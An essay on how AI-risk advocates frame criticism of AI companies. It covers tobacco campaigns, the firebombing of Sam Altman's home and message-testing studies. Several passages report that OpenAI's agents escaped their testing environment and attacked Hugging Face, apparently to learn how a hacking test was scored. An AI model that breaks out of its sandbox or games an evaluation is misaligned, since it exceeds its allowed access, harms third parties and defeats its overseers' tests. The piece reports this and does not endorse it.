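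A speaker can promote enmity without lying. Suppose Alice believes that the leaders of two groups hate each other. She could decline to guess if asked in private. She could share her belief with a colleague who has no ties to either group, or with colleagues who do, or announce it at a meeting that both groups attend. At the extreme, she could write a prominent post telling one leader that the other wants to destroy him. Only the audience and emphasis change, not her belief. The duty of honesty that Soares describes therefore doesn't settle how often an advocate should volunteer her opinion of Sam Altman.

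The essay's public example is a post by Yudkowsky telling Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. The author doubts that they would, but was more troubled that nobody asked in a prominent reply whether it was helpful to set military leaders against AI developers. One reader defended the post as a warning to political leaders in general that the AI companies already treat them as adversaries.

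That defence points to a gap in the argument, since a warning may protect people who haven't noticed that the other side is already hostile. The essay's author accepted that warning people about their enemies can help them, but thought Yudkowsky was stirring up hostility in both directions. Another reader had a different worry about honesty. Plans for governing AI often assume that the heads of rival laboratories can work together at least as well as ordinary business leaders. This reader thought relations between Altman and Amodei had gone well beyond ordinary competition, and that policymakers who didn't hear this would make bad plans. That seems right, and a lawmaker who asks about it should get an honest answer.

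Some readers rejected the premise. One argued that there is no deal to look for with people who insist on building something that will probably kill everyone, and that such people "absolutely are enemies". Another noted that advocates can make people angry by pointing to negligence, without claiming that anyone is malicious.

The essay offers no measurements, and its author says it is hard to judge how much any single statement promotes enmity. The risk is clearest in the race between the companies. Camp A's reasoning depends on the belief that somebody worse will win if the good people stop, so an advocate who persuades Anthropic's engineers that Altman is a villain gives them a stronger reason to beat OpenAI, even though she wants them to slow down. Karnofsky's worry about officials who want to outrun China applies here on a smaller scale.

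Restraint also keeps open the possibility of help from inside AI companies, because an advocate who has called all their employees evil is badly placed to ask any of them for support. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of these employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They may have signed because critics spoke to them kindly, because critics shamed them, or because of what they saw at work, and signing a letter is a much smaller step than resigning. But the letter makes it hard to treat the staff of these companies as uniformly hostile.

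### Acts, companies and people

One reader of the essay on enmity distinguished between saying that someone is doing a bad thing and saying that he is the kind of person who does bad things. An engineer who is called a murderer may conclude that he has nothing to lose by behaving worse. A friend who might have talked him out of the job may decide that he cannot be persuaded. "Mass manslaughterer" is an ugly phrase, but another reader suggested that it would be more accurate than "mass murderer" because the developers do not intend anyone's death, a distinction that a court would also make.

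An advocate can aim the same criticism at an act, a company or a person:

- "Trying to build a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control is reckless."
- "OpenAI is a reckless company, because it is trying to build a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control."
- "Sam Altman is a reckless man, because he is trying to build a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control."

An OpenAI engineer could agree with the sentence about the act and still respect herself and her colleagues. A legislator can turn it into a rule that applies to everyone. Its weakness is that it names nobody, so every company can agree with it without accepting that it applies to them.

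Calling Altman a reckless man suggests the wrong remedy, because a new chief executive could inherit the same plan, investors and deadline of March 2028. Advocates who condemn individuals are also more likely to make claims about motive, and the record supports few of those. Calling OpenAI a reckless company avoids singling out one person, but it judges the company's conduct as a whole, and the company could respond by pointing to its pauses and the model it shelved.

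An advocate can avoid most of the insult of calling developers opponents, while still keeping most of the accountability, by naming the company and condemning what it is doing. For example, she could say, "OpenAI is trying to build a superintelligence that it does not know how to control, and that is reckless."

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took roughly this approach when he sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing models it knew were dangerous, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped from their testing environment. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack an entirely foreseeable result of OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI can contest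 all of this in court. The accusations are severe, but they concern decisions, which documents and witnesses can confirm or refute, and the opening pages do not depend on anyone's opinion of Altman's character.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* condemns both the companies and their chief executives. It calls the race a form of tyranny, and says that the executives don't care what the public wants and that a sane society would put them on trial. Its best argument is about consent. The companies say they want to protect democracy, but they have never asked the public whether it wants superintelligence. An advocate could make that point to almost any audience.

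The anger also leads to mistakes. The writer says Amodei puts the chance that his technology might kill everyone at 25%, but Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly". The writer also says Altman was "outright lying" in 2016 when he spoke of letting people around the world elect representatives to a new governance board, on the grounds that OpenAI never did this. OpenAI did drop the plan, but the writer is guessing about what Altman intended a decade ago, and the guess gives his defenders something easier to argue about than consent.

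### The "truth" campaign against tobacco companies

Supporters of condemnation can point to tobacco, where campaigners attacked an industry's conduct and smoking fell. In 1998 the five largest American cigarette manufacturers settled with the attorneys general of 46 states, and some of the money funded a new nonprofit. In the early 2000s the nonprofit ran "truth", a national advertising campaign that showed teenagers how the companies behaved. *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* puts the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who smoked at 23% when the campaign began and 9% in 2013. Many other things changed over those years, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the campaign.

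Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of attacking the industry. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* describes a survey that followed the same young people over time. Those who had seen the "truth" campaign were more likely to hold anti-smoking beliefs later, whether their earlier beliefs put them at high or low risk of smoking. The survey also covered "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign by the cigarette maker Philip Morris that did not attack the industry. Young people who remembered it were more likely to hold anti-smoking beliefs only if they were at low risk to begin with.

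This is encouraging for people who favour accusation, because "truth" seems to have reached those who did not already agree with it. But the two campaigns differed in style as well as in whom they blamed. Teenagers also chose what to watch and remember, so those who recalled "truth" may have differed from the rest in ways the survey didn't capture.

Hersey and colleagues looked directly at opinions of the tobacco companies in another study, summarised in *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*. They compared young adults in states with aggressive campaigns against the industry with those in states without them, and reported the differences as odds ratios. The odds of an opinion are the number of people who hold it divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other.

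| Belief about cigarette companies | Odds ratio, campaign states against others |
|---|---|
| They lie | 1.6 |
| They try to cover up the bad things they have done | 1.6 |
| They target teenagers to replace smokers who die | 1.6 |
| They deny that cigarettes cause cancer and other diseases | 1.7 |
| They deny that cigarettes are addictive | 2.0 |

For example, if half of the young adults in the other states believed that cigarette companies lie, an odds ratio of 1.6 would mean that about 62% believed it in the campaign states, a sizeable difference. Young adults with negative beliefs about the companies also tended to dislike the industry, and those who disliked it tended to have progressed less toward regular smoking. However, states that pay for aggressive campaigns may also tax cigarettes more heavily, and people who don't smoke may find it easier to think badly of cigarette companies.

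The most quoted result is about behaviour. According to the same review, Farrelly and colleagues followed adolescents from 1997 to 2004 and estimated that "truth" may have kept as many as 450,000 young people from starting to smoke between 2000 and 2004. The later cost analysis changes this to "more than 450,000", which turns an upper estimate into a minimum. Advocates who cite the campaign should use the more cautious "as many as".

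AI advocates would also struggle to match the funding. Florida ran its own "truth" campaign from 1998 as part of a youth programme with a budget of $78 million, according to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*. By 2003 the state was spending only $1 million and had effectively ended it.

The comparison with AI fails first because voters can't protect themselves individually. A teenager who stops trusting a cigarette company can protect herself immediately by not smoking, but a voter who stops trusting OpenAI remains just as exposed to superintelligence until a legislature acts. If she cancels her ChatGPT subscription, other subscribers and investors will still pay for the next training run. The evidence from "truth" therefore supports the claim that accusations can change what people think of an industry, but it gives much less support to the claim that this leads to a law.

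The accusation was also different. Cigarette companies had denied that their product was addictive and caused cancer, and the campaign could show teenagers that they were being deceived. OpenAI publishes its own warnings, so neither this accusation nor the similar one against fossil-fuel companies applies to it easily. An advocate would have to show that a developer knew one thing and told the public another. Bonta comes closest when he alleges in his complaint that OpenAI assured people its tests were under strict control and constant oversight when they were not. That would be a serious deception about how the company tested its models, but it wouldn't support a claim that OpenAI hides the danger of superintelligence.

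Advocates who want safer AI, or a halt they can verify, will need engineers at AI companies to monitor models, report dangerous training runs and explain to regulators how the systems work. The "truth" anti-smoking campaign didn't need anything from the people who made cigarettes.

### Whether extremists help moderates

Some organisations will condemn the developers whatever the others decide, so moderate advocates also need to know how these harsher groups affect them. A "radical flank", an extreme faction within a wider movement, could make the moderates look reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

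*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants, one on the animal rights movement and a preregistered one on the climate movement. In both, people supported a moderate faction more when the movement also had a radical one. The effect came from radical tactics, such as violence or the destruction of property, and not from a more radical agenda.

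This matters for MIRI and its critics. A group can have a radical agenda, such as a worldwide shutdown, or use harsh language, such as calling AI executives wicked, while its tactics consist of books and meetings. The experiments give little reason to think such a group makes everyone else look moderate. No decent advocate could recommend the tactics that did have this effect, even if they worked.

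They also may not work for AI. Participants in an experiment can see that the two factions are separate, but people following the news may not, because a commentator can call an attacker an "activist" for a peaceful group and many readers will never see the correction. People in an online study also only have to say whom they support, not vote on a bill under pressure from lobbyists or decide whether to sign a letter criticising their own employer.

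### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:45 in the morning on 10 April 2026, a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It bounced off, security guards put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Less than two hours later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), he had tried to break the glass doors with a chair and had said he wanted to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers found kerosene, incendiary devices and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

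He faces federal charges and state charges that include attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported this in July, when a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. It isn't certain that he acted alone. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that in June the police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, because they thought she might be a co-conspirator.

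Two days after the firebombing, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot outside the house. Police arrested two people and released them without charge (Metro Weekly, *Sam Altman’s Home Firebombed, Then Shot At Days Later*, 2026). The two reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama.

Moreno-Gama had written about extinction for months. The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an essay published under his name, "A Eulogy for Man", which blames the AI race on "a few insecure men at the top" and describes a warrior willing to kill for his ideas. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that he had also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with podcast hosts, a reference to the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive.

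The campaign group PauseAI, which wants a pause in the development of advanced AI, disclosed in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but a moderator had warned him about one of them. He held no role in the group and attended none of its events. Stop AI, a separate campaign group, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when he was told it would.

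Advocates condemned the attack quickly and without qualification. Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that such violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that nothing hurts a cause more. Most of the cheering came from people who were not advocates. Transformer found Instagram users, many under their own names, asking how to contribute to the suspect's bail.

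Safety groups had also distanced themselves from violent language before the attack. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, parted with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn them down", meaning the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the work down. Stop AI had removed its co-founders over provocative statements about violence.

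Supporters of the industry blamed the advocates anyway. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look at what they had helped incite, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). NonZero Newsletter reports that he singled out the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of the suspect's Discord posts and described a long process of radicalisation by talk of existential risk. Altman himself pointed instead to a critical profile of him in the New Yorker. He also wrote that much criticism of his industry comes from sincere concern, and asked everyone to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

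Moreno-Gama's writings are good evidence that fear of extinction shaped how he explained himself and whom he chose to attack, but much weaker evidence that he would have harmed nobody if he had never read about extinction. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, he might have fixed on another frightening idea and chosen another target. No court has yet examined the evidence on his state of mind.

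One attack also can't show whether warnings about extinction make violence more likely in general. Suppose a million people read such warnings and one of them threw a firebomb. The warnings might have raised the risk tenfold from almost nothing, or they might have had no effect. Because such attacks are very rare, researchers would need to compare many people who had read the warnings with many similar people who hadn't to find out which was true.

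Other movements offer only slight evidence about whether talk of catastrophe radicalises people. Transformer argues that if it reliably did, decades of climate warnings would have led to more violence. That makes a large effect less likely, but climate campaigners rarely tell people that a handful of executives could kill them all within a few years.

Milder subjects attract violence too, so an advocate who talks about electricity bills instead of extinction still faces this problem. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". The police gave no details of a suspect or motive. Researchers at Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI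 policy or data centres.

PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because frightened people who find no lawful way to act may end up alone and desperate. That is plausible, but this case doesn't support it well, since the suspect had been on PauseAI's server for two years without taking up what it offered. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it was wrong to blame the safety community. But he also said that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action, and that preventing this takes continuous effort.

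Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told CNN that the movement as a whole was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticised its radical fringe. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, feared that such attacks would discredit everyone. OpenAI showed some sign of both effects. Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works there on aligning AI with human values, replied publicly that it was bad to lump all critics together as doomers and suggest that they shouldn't voice their concerns. He softened his view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full. Advocates who treat everyone at OpenAI as an enemy would have to include Wolfe.

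An advocate can take some precautions without knowing what caused the attack. If she tells an audience that a few named men have decided to kill everyone and that nobody can lawfully stop them, she gives a disturbed listener a target and no peaceful way to act. She can instead say that OpenAI's plan could kill everyone, that Congress could stop it, and that a vote on a particular bill is coming up. This is just as frank about the danger and also gives the rest of the audience something to do.

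## What message tests show

Soares and Trippenbach both predict how listeners will react. Researchers can check some of their predictions with message tests, which compare how people respond to different wordings or themes. In the tests so far, people who had to choose between messages tended to choose those about jobs or children over those about extinction. Extinction messages also did badly when people said what would move them to act. But these tests mostly compare one harm with another, while advocates disagree over a sentence that describes a goal: "OpenAI is trying to build superintelligence."

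### Choosing between 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues ran their message test on 20 and 21 October 2025 with 1,063 Americans from online survey panels. They wrote three messages of similar length on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

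Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey.

The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose a message about layoffs appears 3,500 times, and people pick it as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times. Its score is (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or +0.20. If a message about extinction appears equally often, and people pick it as most compelling 600 times and least compelling 1,300 times, it scores −0.20. People choosing at random among four messages would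 pick each one as most compelling and least compelling a quarter of the time each, which gives a score of zero. Analysts often use a statistical model instead, but the logic is the same.

MaxDiff forces people to choose between messages. On an ordinary rating scale, a respondent can give every message four out of five, which doesn't help a campaigner decide which one to print. But every MaxDiff question produces exactly one winner and one loser, so the 18 messages would have been ranked from first to last whether they had persuaded everyone to write to Congress or no one. The scores measure relative preference, so they cannot show that any message changed anyone's mind.

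Messages about jobs ranked first on average, and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. The paper's abstract says this held "across all demographics", but in the detailed results existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

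Other themes also depended on the audience. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, and women liked the messages about children more than men did. Messages about inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so an advocate speaking to retired conservatives may be able to start with a catastrophic risk. Soares would object if the advocate's real fear was superintelligence and she never mentioned it.

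Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance had little effect on the scores. But three sentences may not be enough to represent a theme. One mental health message read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People disliked it so much that it lowered the score for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. A different writer might have written better sentences about extinction, or worse ones about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its tactic (describing a risk, telling a story or appealing to consensus). That makes it less likely that extinction lost only because of poor wording, but they also acknowledge that they tested only a small number of the vast range of possible messages.

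Respondents said which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Their guesses are weaker evidence than actual signatures, particularly for messages about jobs, a subject the focus groups seldom treated as political.

None of the six themes was about what developers are trying to build. Even if a message mentioned a company's aim, the survey could not isolate the effect of mentioning it, because the messages also differed in the harm they described. An advocate can reasonably cite the results against opening with extinction, but not against saying that OpenAI is trying to build superintelligence, since she could say this in a message about jobs.

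The researchers also recommend two audiences, which they identified in their earlier five-country survey, not in the message test. They asked respondents to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, then sorted the respondents statistically into 20 groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" mostly have mid-level white-collar jobs and are twice as likely as the average person to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. "World Guardians" are richer and slightly older, vote and sign petitions, and feel that their own jobs are fairly safe. They worry more about future generations, and 57% are concerned about AI making decisions in war. Jobs was the most effective topic in the message test, but an advocate might do better with World Guardians by talking about their grandchildren's future.

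### Rating a message while it plays

A dial test measures reactions more directly. People listen to a recording and continuously adjust a dial to show how persuasive they find it, so researchers can see which phrases raised or lowered their ratings. Diffusion's *UK Compass* reports a test of five messages, drawing on a December 2025 survey of 2,911 British adults. The dial ran from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, and people gave a separate rating after having time to think.

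One message warned about "runaway risks" and asked for safeguards to keep AI under human control. Its score after ten seconds was 53.9, while the other four messages, about an independent regulator, copyright, workers and innovation, were all above 61. Its final score was 66.1, the lowest of the five, and it briefly fell below 50 after the recording ended.

Most groups raised their scores for the long-term message substantially in their considered ratings. The group that Diffusion calls Alarmed Populists, whose votes are among the most likely to shift, gave it 77. The innovation message, which promised growth and trusted AI, had the best start on the dial but ended with the lowest considered rating, 67.1. The long-term message is therefore riskier for an advocate with ten seconds of radio time than for one with half an hour before a parliamentary committee.

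In the focus groups, some participants flatly rejected the idea of losing control. One called it "scaremongering" and compared it to fears that computers would fail in the year 2000. Another said people could just pull the plug. The objection about pulling the plug is factual, so an advocate could try explaining why a capable system might copy itself elsewhere or persuade someone to leave it running, though nobody tested whether this helps.

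The message about a regulator included a proposal for a body with legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe AI systems. When the recording reached that proposal, ratings in every group rose by 11 to 18 points within 12 seconds. Keeping control of AI was evidently popular when the message included an institution with the power to switch systems off. MIRI asks governments to prepare a different kind of off-switch, one that would halt dangerous AI development, and this result gives it some reason to mention that request early.

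Diffusion concludes that the best messages name who is responsible, what harm they are doing and what should be done about it. The copyright message, which blamed technology firms led by American billionaires, had the highest considered rating, at 75.4. When it called their conduct "robbery", the average rose by 11.6 points in eight seconds. This is encouraging for advocates who want to name OpenAI, but five messages are too few to show that blaming the firms caused the high rating. The messages also differed in subject and proposed remedy, and people may care more about paying artists than about runaway AI.

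The workers message contained a claim similar to those advocates make about developers, that "global corporations want to replace British workers with AI" and pocket the profits. At that point two of the six groups turned against the message, and their ratings fell to lows of 47.5 and 48.9. Diffusion thinks these listeners were objecting to the prospect of losing jobs and not to the message. That is possible, and the ratings recovered when the message moved on to what should be done. But the dial was supposed to measure persuasiveness, and Diffusion interpreted the long-term message's fall below 50 as disagreement with that message. The listeners may have doubted that corporations want to replace workers, and attributing a motive is risky for the reasons given in the first section.

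The focus groups also objected to the patriotic opening of the workers message. Several professionals thought it sounded like something written for supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK, although they agreed with the message's demand for worker protections. One, an employment lawyer, suggested naming people who work in call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms instead. The same care applies when advocates describe OpenAI, because listeners can accept a claim and still dislike the people it seems to associate them with.

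The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) gives nearly the opposite advice about blame. The institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate social issues, recommends that communicators move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harms, and help people understand how AI can be designed to reduce bias and serve the public. An advocate who wants Congress to stop a company's training run has a different task, which would be hard to do without mentioning the company.

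### Replacing a warning with an incident

The American research firm Engagious tried to make severe risks believable by describing something that had already happened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who rated scripts moment by moment and discussed them.

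In the first round, at the end of July, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Part of the reason may be that people who distrust a company also distrust its warnings, or suspect that the warnings are advertising. In a five-country survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, 42% of people said AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% said they do. But the survey doesn't explain why liberals and conservatives reacted differently.

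For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the three men's warnings with a description of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently more to learn how OpenAI's hacking test was scored than to steal the answers.

Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals. People brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek* as comparisons for something real, not as reasons to dismiss it.

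The script began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then described the break-in, moved to catastrophic misuse and AI that threatens people by itself, and ended with proposed laws. John Sherman recommends a similar order. The participants' response is some evidence that people will follow a speaker from present harms to extreme ones, but they did so in one session with a moderator in the room, which is easier than keeping supporters together over a campaign of several months. Engagious didn't compare this order with a script that opened with superintelligence.

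The size of the effect is uncertain. Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't give the number of participants. No comparison group heard the old script in August, when the news might have made people more worried anyway. The firm had also made other changes. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think it applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also admitted in the script that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have made the rest more convincing.

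Still, the break-in is a good candidate for the main cause, because participants reacted to it directly. Advocates can cite it without exaggeration to support the claim that OpenAI did not keep its agents under control. It also makes a later loss of control easier to imagine, but it is not evidence that OpenAI can build superintelligence.

In the first round, participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included testing by the Department of Energy, incident reporting, an emergency kill switch, and state laws if Congress did nothing. Advocates who want only those measures may not need to persuade people that AI could kill them. But the groups weren't voting on whether to end the race to superintelligence, and people probably wouldn't accept such a drastic measure without a comparably serious reason.

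### Experiments with random assignment

In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign people to receive different messages. The groups should then be similar apart from the message, so a large enough difference in their answers is probably due to it. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three such experiments, with 10,800 people in total, to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is already doing. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits.

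The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. This answers Loi and Bender better than any count of grants could. Participants in all the groups were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, which fits the case for starting with immediate harms. But people taking a survey can worry more about one harm without worrying less about another. A legislator with time for one AI bill or a newspaper editor with one front page has to choose, and the experiments don't show whether catastrophic headlines would draw their attention away from immediate harms.

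Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tested how willing people were to act after reading about different AI harms. In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, having registered its plan in advance. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that extinction was the least mobilising harm, scoring 14 out of 100. Extinction also ranked low in the American MaxDiff survey, which used a different method, so the low ranking is probably not just a product of one questionnaire.

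The post compares this with real campaigning. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. But attendance also depends on how many people hear about a protest, whether they live nearby and what they think it will achieve, so turnout is weak evidence about the slogan.

Willingness to act is also only what people say they would do. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned to look at tangible actions too, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. Those results would be more useful to an organiser, since many people who say in a survey that they would join a group never do.

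A much smaller experiment tested explanations of why AI might be dangerous. Noah Wilson randomly gave 100 Americans one of four short texts:

- expert warnings about AI
- an explanation of how AI can follow its instructions too literally and seek resources to achieve its goals
- an analogy for superintelligence
- a story about people gradually losing control

After about three minutes of reading, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

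The story about gradual loss of control had the largest average effect on both questions, but the differences between the texts were small enough that they could be due to chance. For concern, the p-value was 0.179, meaning that if all four texts worked equally well, about 18% of such experiments would still show differences at least this large. After reading the text about superintelligence, 52% of people said they were moderately or much more concerned. This is weak evidence that a direct explanation of superintelligence can raise concern, at least when people have agreed to read one.

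But Wilson had no control group, and he asked participants to judge their own change of mind. People who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and twenty of the participants were his friends and family. He calls the study a pilot, and it should be treated as one. The 79% figure does not mean that three minutes of reading would change the minds of four in five voters.

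The effect of the speaker's authority needs separate experiments. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments, published in *Science Communication*, in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI. The messages favoured AI, so the result doesn't carry over directly to warnings, but it does suggest that people listen when scientists agree. This is relevant to advocates because Engagious tested warnings from company leaders and not from independent scientists. Conservatives might have reacted differently to a Nobel laureate with no shares in an AI company. In the American MaxDiff survey, however, appeals to consensus did less well than plain statements about risks to jobs and children.

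### Why the results differ by framing

| Framing | Audience | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Americans, especially those aged 65 and over | Choice between messages (Trippenbach and colleagues) | First of six themes |
| Jobs | British adults | Persuasiveness after reflection (Diffusion) | 72 out of 100, third of five messages |
| Children | Americans, especially women and those aged 65 and over | Choice between messages (Trippenbach and colleagues) | Second of six themes, with the least variation between messages |
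| Weapons of mass destruction | Americans, mainly Trump voters and the oldest respondents | Choice between messages (Trippenbach and colleagues) | Modest |
| Loss of control | British adults | Persuasiveness while listening and after reflection (Diffusion) | Lowest of five while listening, much better afterwards |
| Loss of control | 100 Americans | Self-reported change in concern (Wilson) | Largest of four texts, possibly by chance |
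| Extinction | Americans | Choice between messages (Trippenbach and colleagues) | Last of six themes |
| Extinction | British adults | Willingness to act (Social Change Lab) | Least mobilising harm |
| Catastrophic risk in headlines | 10,800 people in three experiments | Concern about catastrophic and immediate harms (Hoes and Gilardi) | More concern about catastrophe, no less about immediate harms |
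| A real incident | Conservative and liberal Americans in focus groups | Moment-by-moment ratings and discussion (Engagious) | Made severe risks plausible to both |

Messages about extinction do worst when people compare extinction with other harms or say what would make them act. They do better when researchers ask only whether a warning made people more concerned about catastrophe. These results are compatible, because a headline can make someone more worried about extinction while she still thinks a message about her daughter's job is more likely to make her write to Congress.

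An advocate should therefore rely on the test that matches her purpose. If she wants signatures this month, the evidence favours messages about jobs or children. If she wants people to know that the danger exists, she can tell them about it without making them forget their other worries. If they think the danger is far-fetched, citing an incident may help more than citing another executive's warning.

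Most of these studies measured people's reactions within minutes of a single message. In a real campaign, people hear a message many times, from friends as well as strangers, and opponents answer it. Engagious, a research firm, tested an optimistic script for the other side, and participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. But the script was weak, so the test is a poor guide to how people would respond to an advertising campaign by companies with far more money.

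### Believing in superhuman AI without worrying about it

The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults about AI in April 2023. This wasn't an experiment, because it didn't vary the message, and opinion may have changed in the more than three years since. But the poll asked about both parts of the advocate's argument, AI that surpasses people and the harm that might follow.

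An estimated 67% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to become smarter than people, but 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about its negative effects. Worry was most strongly associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good, less strongly with expecting it to cause extinction within 50 years, and least with expecting it to become smarter than people.

If this pattern still holds, an advocate who says only "OpenAI is trying to build AI that outperforms every human" may not worry her listeners. Many of them already expect such AI, and some may look forward to it, so she also has to explain why it would be dangerous. However, the poll didn't mention that particular companies are deliberately pursuing such AI, or that one of them hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Hearing about a named company with a deadline could worry people more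 than a general belief about the future of AI does, but the poll doesn't show whether it would.

Other comparisons in the same poll suggest how much wording might matter. In a Monmouth University poll that described AI as computers that can think for themselves, 9% expected it to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in the Rethink Priorities poll. When YouGov asked about human extinction without giving a time limit, 44% thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause it. When Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years, 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely, and 9% thought so for the next ten years.

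These gaps are large, but the pollsters also used different answer options, samples and dates, so nobody can attribute them to wording alone. Within YouGov's own polling, support for a pause in some AI research stayed between 58% and 61% across three versions of the question, one of which included an opposing argument. Rethink Priorities found 51% with a more neutral question. Support for a pause seems to survive moderate changes in wording, which gives advocates reason to doubt anyone who promises that the right phrase will transform public opinion.

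### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes only the description of what a developer is trying to build and keeps everything else the same. The experiment would be simple to run. Half the participants would read:

- "OpenAI is building new AI systems, which it plans to offer to businesses and to the public around the world. I think this could kill most people. Congress should require safety tests before companies train such systems."

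The other half would read:

- "OpenAI says it is working towards superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. I think this could kill most people. Congress should require safety tests before companies train such systems."

Both texts have the same company, harm and proposed law, and they are about the same length, so if the two groups answer differently, the stated goal is the likely reason. The researchers should write several versions of each text and assign them at random, so that the result doesn't depend on one sentence, as it did for the mental health theme in the MaxDiff survey. They could also replace "could kill most people" with "could cost many people their jobs" for half of each group. That would show whether naming the goal helps an advocate who starts with job loss as much as one who starts with extinction.

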